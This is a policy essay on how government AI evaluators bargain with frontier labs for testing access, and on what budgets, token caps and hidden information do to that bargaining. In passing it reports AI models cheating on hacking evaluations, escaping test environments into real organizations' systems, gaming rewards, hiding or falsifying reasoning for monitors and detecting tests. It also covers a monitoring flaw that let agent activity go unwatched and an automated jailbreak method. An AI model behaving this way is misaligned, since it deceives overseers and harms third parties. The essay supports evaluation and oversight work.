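Skill and threat are separate sources of bargaining power. A skilled evaluator with no threat behind it gets access of 0.27, an unskilled one with a $2 million threat gets 0.29, and one with neither gets almost no access. The threat more than quadruples the unskilled evaluator's access and increases the skilled evaluator's by a little over half.

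The labs have very different reasons to keep the deals at 0.27 and 0.29, even though the deals look similar. With the skilled evaluator, the lab gains about $0.36 million and would want to continue regardless of the politics. With the unskilled one, it loses about $0.57 million on the testing and accepts it only because refusing would cost more. If the threat disappeared, access would fall to 0.07. A lab in that position also has a reason to supply access that looks deep but reveals little, which a single number for depth cannot capture.

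Different people control the two sources of power as well. An evaluator can become more skilled by hiring well, if its budget allows, but it cannot make a mandate more likely by itself, because ministers and legislators decide whether to impose one.

The example slightly understates the evaluator's position. A mandate would presumably give it access, so it might still get something after a refusal. A 10 percent chance of a mandate that gave it a depth of 1 would raise the Nash solution from 0.42 to 0.45.

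In this model, offering a lab a $2 million benefit for signing has the same effect as threatening it with a $2 million cost for refusing. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes such a reward, which would protect labs that opt in to oversight from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. He includes government testing before release among the safeguards worth encouraging. But his overseers would be private bodies that the government authorizes, so the reward would not automatically give a public evaluator access. Creating the reward would also require a statute, which is the same obstacle that a mandate faces.

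### Stalling and repeated dealings

The calculation assumes that the cost of refusing always affects the deal. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, disputed this use of Nash's rule. They argued that an outside option affects the final deal only if a party would really take it, and their experiment supported them. In the example, no lab would choose a refusal that costs $2 million over a profitable deal at 0.27. If the lab can keep negotiating at no cost, a threat that applies only to an open refusal leaves the deal at 0.27.

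This is a serious problem for evaluators because a lab with a launch date rarely needs to refuse access. It can keep discussing terms until the model is released. The threat of a mandate works only if slow talks also bring a mandate closer, for instance because the government sets a deadline and treats missing it as a refusal. The known terms of the American agreements contain no such deadline.

Labs release new models often, so each deal is one in a series. Glachant's *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements* finds that legally unenforceable agreements with polluters can do more good than legislation when lobbying of Congress is very effective and neither side heavily discounts future costs and benefits. The first condition may well hold for AI. The second is more doubtful, since a lab that expects a rival to overtake it within months will care much more about its current launch than about its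 relations with an evaluator in three years.

Evaluators are more useful when they work with a lab repeatedly. Anthropic found that sustained work lets outside teams learn a system well enough to uncover more complex weaknesses, and OpenAI values ongoing collaboration over one-off pre-launch tests. In the example, this would increase *b*. But repeated deals also let the lab threaten to withhold future access, so an evaluator that publishes a damaging result may not get the next model. Geoffrey Irving's concern to preserve AISI's relationships with labs is a sensible response to that risk.

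### Several labs under one threat

A law would apply to every lab, so each benefits when the others cooperate enough to prevent it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) illustrates the problem with two identical firms that will both have to pay a tax unless their total emissions fall to a target. If both firms cut emissions, each earns $96. If only one does, it has to make the whole reduction and earns $84, while the other earns $100. If neither does, both pay the tax and earn $64. The stable outcome is that exactly one firm cuts, because it would earn $64 instead of $84 if it stopped.

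Meta, which is not among CAISI's announced partners, could benefit in this way if its competitors' cooperation persuades Congress that no law is necessary. The consequences would be worse than in Dawson and Segerson's pollution example, where the firms still meet the target because it doesn't matter which of them emits less. Extra testing of Claude can't make up for a lack of access to Meta's models, because it doesn't show what those models can do.

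Negotiating with all the labs together creates a different difficulty. In *A bargaining model of voluntary environmental agreements*, Manzini and Mariotti (2003) derived a "toughest firm principle": when a regulator bargains with several firms, the one most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the result. The early history of AI testing fits this, since the joint Bletchley statement was much vaguer than the terms the US institute later got from OpenAI and Anthropic separately. But governments had also had another nine months to work out what they wanted, which may explain part of the difference.

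Delay also hurts a lab more when it faces close competition. If a close race doubled the lab's cost of access at every depth, the Nash solution in the example would fall from 0.42 to 0.26, about as much as if the threat were removed altogether.

### Officials with other aims

So far the evaluator has wanted as much access as it could get. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, also assume a regulator that cares only about the public good, and deliberately set aside regulators with other motives. Real officials may also want investment, good relations with a national champion, or to avoid controversy. Suppose the officials in the example prefer not to test beyond a depth of 0.30, because deeper testing might drive the lab abroad. The deal would then fall between 0.20 and 0.30 however large the threat, since neither side would want to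 go further.

Those same officials may influence whether a mandate happens. A minister who promises an industry no new rules lowers *p* for the evaluator, whatever the evaluator's staff want.

### A threat that nobody believes

The bargain depends on the lab's own estimate of *p*. If its executives are sure that no law is coming, *F* consists only of lost reputation. The disclaimer about licensing in Executive Order 14409 encourages that belief, but the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the government could act without a new law.

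The effect of a single show of force may not last, though. *Nonpoint pollution control* (Segerson and Wu, 2006) models farmers whose runoff pollutes shared water. The regulator promises not to tax them as long as the water stays clean enough. If the farmers meet the standard once and face no further threat of a tax, they have no reason to continue their efforts, so they stop unless the measures they took are permanent. Testing is like the measures farmers can drop, because it has to start again with each model. Labs that cooperated in July 2026 because of what happened to Anthropic in June will continue only if they think it could happen again.

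The size of *R* also matters, and some labs may not fear a mandate much. OpenAI wrote in 2026 of working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements. A lab that expects to help write the law, or that could comply more easily than its rivals, might think a mandate would do it almost no harm. Threatening that lab with legislation would achieve little, even if everyone believed the law was coming.

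Labs can also work to make a mandate less likely. Segerson and Miceli took the chance of legislation as fixed, but *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) treated it as the outcome of a contest between a green lobby and a polluters' lobby. In the worked example, halving *p* from 10 to 5 percent would reduce the Nash solution from 0.42 to 0.36 and save the lab about $0.25 million. The lab could justify spending up to that amount on lobbying for this deal alone.

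A firm's good behavior can reduce the threat of a law, just as lobbying can. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm first cleans up a little on its own initiative and then negotiates. The regulator has to spend effort to get a law passed, and it has less reason to do so once part of the problem has gone. With a law less likely, the firm is under less pressure to accept a demanding agreement. In the model, this early clean-up leaves society worse off when a voluntary agreement follows it, but better off when the regulator can only legislate. The result depends on the regulator's effort affecting the chance of a law. If effort affects only how strict the law is, the early clean-up does neither good nor harm overall.

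The access Anthropic and OpenAI have given METR, Apollo Research and other private evaluators could work like the firm's early clean-up. It probably improves safety, but it also gives legislators one less reason to require labs to open their models to a public evaluator.

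## What small budgets do to testing

CAISSI, the American center, receives $10 million a year. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November 2026 put that at about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave its own figure as £66 million in mid-2026. With a $10 million government loan spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, CAISSI's operating budget comes to about $15 million, according to the Washington think tank IFP. The United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the whole government budget.

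Anthropic has far more money than government evaluators. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which covers the company's October filing for a stock market listing. That is about $49 million a day, a rate at which CAISI's annual allocation would last about five hours and AISI's less than two days. Anthropic also held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). It can therefore outbid a public evaluator for any staff or computing hardware that both want. These sums do not show what Anthropic spends on safety, since it uses its computers mainly to build and sell models.

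### Hiring and keeping specialists

IFP's cost estimate for CAISSI assumes that each technical employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and costs about $350,000 in total. At that rate, $10 million pays for fewer than 30 people, compared with AISI's 100 or more, and leaves nothing for computing. Anthropic had 5,300 employees of all kinds at the end of September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

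The filing also gives a rough idea of what those employees earn in shares. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, but a profit of $1.6 billion excluding stock pay and non-cash charitable gifts, so those two items came to about $2.3 billion. Even if only half of that was stock pay, it averaged more than $200,000 per employee in six months, on top of salary.

IFP thinks CAISSI can compete for senior researchers only by paying above the ordinary federal cap, which special hiring authorities allow. A House bill to establish the center in law would limit how many of these higher-paid "critical technical experts" it could hire, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove the limit, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

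When testers leave, an evaluator also loses the familiarity with a lab's systems that they built up over repeated tests. CAISI has lost staff as well as two directors this year. Pay isn't the only consideration, though, and some people with attractive alternatives will work for a government. AISI's chief scientist and research director, for example, have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

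### Paying for computation

AI models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and labs charge by the token. Evaluators cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task. If the cap is low, a capable model can run out before it finishes, and its score makes it look weaker than it is.

AISI's researchers measured this effect in mid-2026. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 frontier models on seven sets of tasks, two of which covered hacking:

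- In 71 "capture the flag" tasks, a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, tried each task five times, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.
- In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step network attack, five models made five attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

The models learned whether they had succeeded, but not how close they had come. All ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so even that budget was too small to show everything they could do. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. The other two were the oldest, which seems to have been too weak to get further, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, which had already completed most of the steps.

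A companion article, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, translates this into the time a skilled human would need. The best models could complete hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 80 percent reliability when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks of about 14 hours when given 50 million. AISI had used the lower cap for its earlier estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing. For models released over the past year, the growth trend was about 60 percent steeper at the higher cap. A government that relied on the cheaper tests would therefore have underestimated both how capable the models were and how quickly they were improving.

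The effect varies a lot by subject. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on a set of medical questions from 16,000 tokens to 10 million, scores rose by only 0.3 points. More computing seems to help most when a model can check its own work, as in hacking, where it can usually see whether a break-in has succeeded. The hacking results came from earlier tests outside the study's main controlled design, so comparisons between models are less certain than the finding that each one improved with more tokens.

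Raising the token cap improves hacking tests and costs little. AISI's earlier study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, put the average cost of an attempt with a 50-million-token cap at around $10, and the maximum below $60. At the average price, five attempts at all 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, which even CAISSI can afford. Criminals can also afford $10 an attempt, so they could use abilities that tests with a low cap miss.

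The cost rises quickly beyond that point. Each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain costs twice as much as the one before. The latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens per task. In a software test by the research group Epoch AI, one model used up to a billion tokens.

Evaluators also have to examine the results. IFP notes that they must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it solved a problem properly, forced its way to an answer or failed because the question was flawed. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, so an unchecked score may mean little. For CAISI, the shortage of people to do this work is probably a more serious problem than the price of tokens. IFP's costing sets computing at only 8 percent of staff and overhead costs,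 or under $6 million of a full budget of $84 million.

### Building tests the labs lack

IFP would assign few CAISI staff to measuring general ability, which industry already does well, and more to questions such as whether a foreign model contains a backdoor. Developing tests and standards is the largest of the four areas of work in IFP's cost estimate, at $24.6 million a year.

AISI's experience suggests that IFP is optimistic, at least about hacking, in expecting many of these tests to run for years before they need major updates. In March 2026, AISI published results for seven models on two purpose-built simulated networks, one of them The Last Ones. By June, a version of Mythos Preview had completed the attacks on both networks from start to finish. Once one model has beaten a network, that network is much less useful for judging whether the next model is more dangerous, so evaluators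 have to keep building harder ones.

Tests of dangerous abilities also need secure facilities. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine hacking evaluation. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made since and the work that remained. A lab could reasonably ask for proof that such work is complete before it shares its next prototype, so an evaluator that cannot pay for good containment has an even weaker bargaining position.

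### Covering several releases at once

Labs choose release dates without regard to an evaluator's workload. In the spring of 2026, AISI published hacking evaluations of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within about a month of each other. In July, it compared leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. That month it also worked with the American center to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3.

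An evaluator that can afford only one team for each type of risk has to split that team when two models arrive together, or test one of them late. It also has less reason to bargain for early access. If its staff can use only one week with a model, it gains nothing by insisting on four, and a lab can offer the extra weeks without giving anything up.

Evaluators can share the work through joint testing and reduce it with better methods. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. This saves computing, but it doesn't solve staff shortages, such as having too few biologists to test two models in the same week.

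### Credits and tools from the labs

AISI has priority access to the UK's public computing facilities, which are worth more than £1.5 billion. It can run open-weight models on them, but most tests of closed models, which matter most, run on the lab's own servers. The lab therefore controls how much computing a test can use, even if the evaluator pays for it.

If the lab also gives the evaluator free credits, it effectively sets the size of the test. The difference between 2 hours and 14 hours in AISI's results came entirely from the token budget. A lab could offer early access to an unprotected model, provide few tokens, and receive a reassuring report without having refused anything. The evaluator might also hesitate to publish a harsh result if its next tests depended on more free credits.

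If the evaluator paid for its own use of the model, that would remove the second problem but not the first, because the lab could still limit how fast the evaluator uses the model. An agreement could guarantee a minimum number of tokens. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which would give it a technical basis for demanding such a guarantee. The evaluator could also publish scores at several budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend, so that readers can see whether the model was still improving when the test stopped.

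AISI built its own testing software, Inspect, and made it public, so it does not need a lab's programs to run tests or score the answers. But even with more money, it would still need the lab's help to test safeguards.

### When a small team is enough

Budgets do not fully explain which evaluators get access. CAISI has agreements with five labs on about one-eighth of AISI's funding, and Anthropic bypassed the better-funded AISI in September 2026.

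A few people with rare knowledge, such as the American government's nuclear weapons specialists, can be worth more to a lab than a large team that runs standard tests. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that finds universal jailbreaks in even the best-defended systems. Any lab would want to know about such an attack before criminals discovered it. In the bargaining model, a team with this kind of expertise has a high *b*, the benefit that testing brings the lab. But a small team's *b* can fall sharply when one or two people leave.

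OpenAI has asked the US government to spend more on its AI evaluator. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed making the evaluator the main federal institution for frontier safety. An OpenAI newsletter, *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, called for permanent funding, flexible hiring and access to classified computers, but insisted that developers should remain responsible for deciding when to release a model. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, Altman took the same position in Washington that month, calling for more money for testing and no requirement for government approval before release.

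This is good evidence that labs value a competent evaluator. A self-interested lab would also ask for this, since the public would pay for better testing and the lab would keep the final decision.

### Proposals for more money

Most of the American proposals would at least double CAISI's $10 million. Among the legislative proposals, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would authorize the most for the center, based on the amount Tech Jacks Solutions reported. The act is a discussion draft that would also create wider rules for frontier AI.

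| Proposal | Amount per year | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill to establish the center in law | $20 million, 2027–2032 | Approved by committee, June 2026 | Roll Call |
| IFP's minimal version | $26 million | Think tank estimate | IFP |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Sent to Congress | IFP |
| IFP's full version | $84 million | Think tank estimate | IFP |
| Obernolte's amendment to the House bill | $100 million | Withdrawn, June 2026 | Roll Call |
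| Great American AI Act | $100 million, 2027–2029 | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Tech Jacks Solutions |

Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient", but admitted that nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

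This support doesn't guarantee the center any money, because an authorization only permits Congress to spend up to a certain amount, and the money itself has to come from a separate appropriation. In May 2026 House appropriators proposed to cut NIST, the center's parent agency, by $160 million to around $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). That cut would also make it harder to follow IFP's advice to move money to the center from elsewhere in NIST. In November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, the Associated Press still gave the allocation as $10 million.

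IFP also supports the EPIC Act, which would create a nonprofit foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work. IFP would still have Congress fund the center's core tasks. If labs became major donors, the foundation could recreate the problem of free credits on a larger scale.

A law could help even without much new money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the House bill would let CAISI continue its current work with more stability, which might attract talent and make the center harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

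## What labs know that evaluators cannot see

Labs know many things about their models that outside testers cannot observe, which economists call information asymmetry. This weakens the evaluator before any negotiation begins, because it cannot ask for a model, test result or incident report that it does not know exists. A larger budget only helps the evaluator examine what the lab has shown it.

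### Models that stay inside the lab

More than two dozen people told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that the companies had found these models difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources were anonymous, but neither company disputed their main claim in the replies Mills quoted. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." There is also public evidence of the gap, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

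Pre-deployment testing would miss a model used only inside a lab, even though internal models do some of the lab's most sensitive work. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a compromised model used for AI research could manipulate safety studies, put exploitable flaws into code or poison its successors' training data. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) ranks internal systems among the least governed, since most product rules apply only on release.

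Labs can give outsiders access to their internal models when they want to. Charnock and colleagues note that in 2026 METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for one risk assessment. CAISI has tested some unreleased models, but outsiders don't know whether a lab meant to keep any of them internal.

### Other versions, and how labs train them

Evaluators usually test a single snapshot of a model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that labs keep adjusting their internal models, connecting them to new systems and giving them new tools and permissions. A reassuring result in March may therefore not hold for the version that staff are using in June. Investigators may also need earlier versions to work out when a dangerous behavior first appeared.

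How a model was trained affects how far its test results can be trusted. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. Mills's sources said that more capable models become better at gaming those rewards, and that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. An evaluator who knew that training had rewarded good behavior in test-like situations would trust a good score less.

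Full access would not solve this problem. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that disclosure is no longer enough once models can detect a test and adjust their behavior, even if the overseer has the weights and training logs. Rost's wider comparison of six oversight arrangements relies on one analyst's ratings, but this narrower argument seems right. The lab itself may not know how its model behaves when unobserved, and if so, evaluators could not get that information through an agreement with the lab.

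### The lab's own test results

Labs choose which of their internal results to publish and how to summarize them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

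The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but hid how close that estimate was to two, which mattered for judging the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

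Internal evidence can also be too weak to support the conclusion drawn from it. METR noted that Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not examine. In its review of that report, METR (2026) judged that the case did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

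### METR's redacted assessment

In November 2026 METR published a much more detailed study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa, METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models.

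Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them. Scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR therefore had to rely on other evidence, much of which readers cannot see.

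The redactions covered most of what METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, and it later gave the House of Commons committee the same reason. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly defended the redactions on the same grounds. METR recorded the reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

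Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could learn from these figures which kinds of research are productive. But almost any good evidence about how a lab is speeding up would help another lab do the same, so this reason could justify redacting nearly everything that matters on this question. It also justifies redacting a public report better than it justifies withholding the evidence from AISI or CAISI, which don't build competing models.

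Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about this. Readers know about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it.

### Incidents

The labs have far more incidents to examine than the few the public has heard about. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, September 2026) described investigations by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers. Tens of thousands of incidents probably include many minor ones, but an evaluator without the records cannot tell which are serious.

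After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments during hacking tests and broken into the production systems of three organizations. In August, NPR reported a similar break-in by a Meta model. Some of Anthropic's incidents initially went undetected, so even a lab that reported everything it knew would have reported them late.

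Finding such weaknesses can require access to the company's own systems as well as the model. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

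Outsiders who arrive after an incident may still see only part of it. METR and Redwood Research, another private research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

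California law requires labs to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Mehta notes that at the federal level, neither CAISSI nor the Commerce Department's export control bureau has a mandate to require incident reports.

### Why silence does not give a lab away

In theory, an evaluator should not need to see everything, because it should be able to infer bad news from a lab's silence. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), analyzed sellers who know how good their product is and can either prove its quality or keep quiet about it, but cannot lie.

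Suppose labs have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each wants outsiders to think its score is as high as possible. If every lab kept quiet, outsiders would assume each had the average score, 50. Labs above 50 would gain by publishing, which would leave only labs between 0 and 50 silent. Outsiders would then assume a silent lab's score was 25, so every lab above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a lab with a score of zero has nothing to gain by publishing. The labs disclose their scores without being forced to, because outsiders assume the worst of any lab that stays silent.

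The argument fails if disclosure is costly. Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), studied managers whose disclosures carry a cost, for instance because they help competitors. Suppose publishing costs a lab the equivalent of 10 points. If all labs below some score *x* stay silent, outsiders assume that a silent lab has a score of *x*/2. A lab exactly at the cutoff gets the same from either choice, so

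*x* − 10 = *x*/2

and *x* is 20. Labs under 20 stay silent, and outsiders assume a score of 10 for all of them. They know that these labs did badly, but cannot tell a lab with 19 from a lab with 1.

Silence is even less informative when outsiders do not know whether a result exists. Ronald Dye analyzed this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that disclosure is free again, but outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that a lab never ran the test. Of 100 labs, 50 then have no result, and outsiders expect them to be average, at 50. Another *x*/2 labs have a result below the cutoff, with an average of *x*/2. The cutoff is the score that equals the average of all the silent labs:

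*x* = (50 × 50 + *x*/2 × *x*/2) ÷ (50 + *x*/2)

The solution is a score of about 41. Roughly 71 of the 100 labs stay silent, and about 21 of those are hiding a bad result. Outsiders can't tell these labs from the ones that never ran the test, so they assume a score of 41 for every silent lab, although the labs hiding bad results average only about 21.

| Cost of disclosure | Chance that a lab has no result | Labs that stay silent |
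|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Only a lab at 0 |
| 10 | 0% | Under 20 |
| 0 | 10% | Under about 24 |
| 0 | 50% | Under about 41 |
| 10 | 50% | Under about 52 |

Both problems affect frontier AI. The redactions in METR's assessment are an example of costly disclosure, since Anthropic feared the removed material would help its competitors. Unknown internal models and unpublished tests create the uncertainty that Dye described. When METR tells readers that Anthropic has removed something important, they at least learn that the evidence exists.

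The theory also assumes that a bad reputation hurts. A buyer who suspects the worst can pay less, but an evaluator with no legal powers can only share its suspicions with people who can act on them, such as ministers, customers and investors. Labs may also be able to mislead without much risk. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify a report on internal models and that a lab could understate the dangers. They think labs have only weak incentives to do so, however, because a written record could later be used against them.

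### How far companies kept their White House commitments

Public evidence about the promises of 2023 is ambiguous in the same way. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the voluntary commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company shares safety information with governments, and searched for evidence of each in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

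The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored lowest with 13. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with government, based on their memorandums with the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers did not count membership in the institute's industry consortium because they found no evidence that companies gave the government nonpublic information through it.

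Companies scored particularly badly on protecting their model weights from theft. The study gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, apparently because it gives the data company Palantir zero in the first case and full marks in the second. Both averages are low, but a company with good security might score badly because it prefers not to describe that security to potential thieves.

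The study's scores are better evidence of how little outsiders could verify than of how well the companies behaved. A low score does not show that a company broke its promise, because the company may have done the work without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. High scores can mislead too. Many companies received full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound because they didn't make models that produce either. The study also cannot show whether companies changed their behavior because of the commitments, and its evidence is now almost two years old.

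The labs' own safety policies did not promise outsiders much more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on their plans for sharing test results, with scores from 0 to 77 percent. All 12 scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression. An evaluator whose report was suppressed could not point to a written promise, though the scores don't prove that any developer suppressed one.

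### What an evaluator could ask for

An evaluator could make a specific request for each gap, and labs would have serious objections to most of them.

| Gap | Possible request | Reasonable objection |
|---|---|---|
| Internal models | A list, with the date each reached staff and how it differs from public models | It could reveal a new training run long before launch |
| Other versions | Stored snapshots and notice of major changes | Models change constantly, and a thief could misuse an early version with weaker safeguards |
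| Training methods | Whether training used test-like tasks, and how much of the process human experts review | Rivals could copy valuable techniques |
| Internal test results | A register of every test of dangerous abilities, with the full results | Detailed results could spread dangerous knowledge |
| Incidents | A log with transcripts, and access to the model involved | It could lead to lawsuits or expose weaknesses not yet fixed |

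The best first request is probably a confidential register that lists a lab's models, tests and incidents without their contents. It would reveal much less than the results would, but the evaluator would know what to ask for next. In the example with free disclosure, reducing the chance that a lab has no result from 50 to 10 percent lowers the cutoff below which a lab withholds its result from about 41 to 24. The register would have to be complete, and the evaluator would need a way to check that, such as interviewing staff.

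Confidentiality can also make disclosure less risky. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. They distinguish general training practices, which usually reveal no specific vulnerability, from the details of monitoring systems, which could show an attacker how to evade them. A lab could reasonably tell an evaluator more about its training practices than about its monitoring. A government evaluator with cleared staff and secure facilities is a safer recipient of details about biological or nuclear dangers than most private evaluators.

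Theft is a risk even with careful evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues argue that having evaluators work on the lab's premises and equipment is safer than giving them remote access to sensitive systems. On-site evaluators may overhear trade secrets unrelated to their task, but a lab can restrict what they take away and require them to wait longer before joining a competitor than many of its own employees must.

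Legal risk is harder to remove. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a lab could fear being ordered to hand over an evaluator's notes on an incident. As long as access is voluntary, a lab that opens its records takes on this risk while a more secretive competitor avoids it. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could discourage labs from taking part or lead them to offer less access.

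## What happened in other voluntary disclosure schemes

Companies that accepted the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) invitation to report their nanomaterials voluntarily in 2008 took on a legal risk that competitors avoided by not reporting. By law, a company must notify the EPA before it makes a new chemical commercially, and the agency found that 18 of the reported materials might count as new chemicals. Technology Law Source's *Interim report lukewarm response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (2009) said several companies should be relieved that the EPA had disclaimed any regulatory meaning for its findings. But the agency also used what it had learned to follow up with companies that should have filed notices.

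That program is one of several older schemes in which companies could choose whether to give information, accept supervision or improve their conduct. The results varied widely, depending a good deal on what a company lost by refusing.

### Nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are substances engineered at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a meter, where they can behave differently from the same substance in bulk. In the mid-2000s, regulators did not know which nanomaterials were on the market and knew little about their toxicity.

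Britain's environment department, Defra, opened a two-year Voluntary Reporting Scheme in September 2006, after consulting on the design that spring (Defra 2006). To make reporting easy, it let companies fill in any part of the form, reuse paperwork they had prepared for other governments, or report through a trade association. It promised to keep submissions confidential unless their owners agreed otherwise and asked for no new animal tests. It also asked companies to indicate when they held data they did not want to share, which in terms of disclosure theory was a sensible attempt to distinguish withheld results from tests that nobody had run.

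Many respondents to the consultation warned that the scheme depended on industry's willingness to take part, and some wanted it to be mandatory from the start. The department replied that it did not yet have enough evidence to justify that. But the scheme was one of its main ways of collecting that evidence, so a company that stayed silent saved itself some work and also reduced the threat of a mandate by helping to keep the case for one weak.

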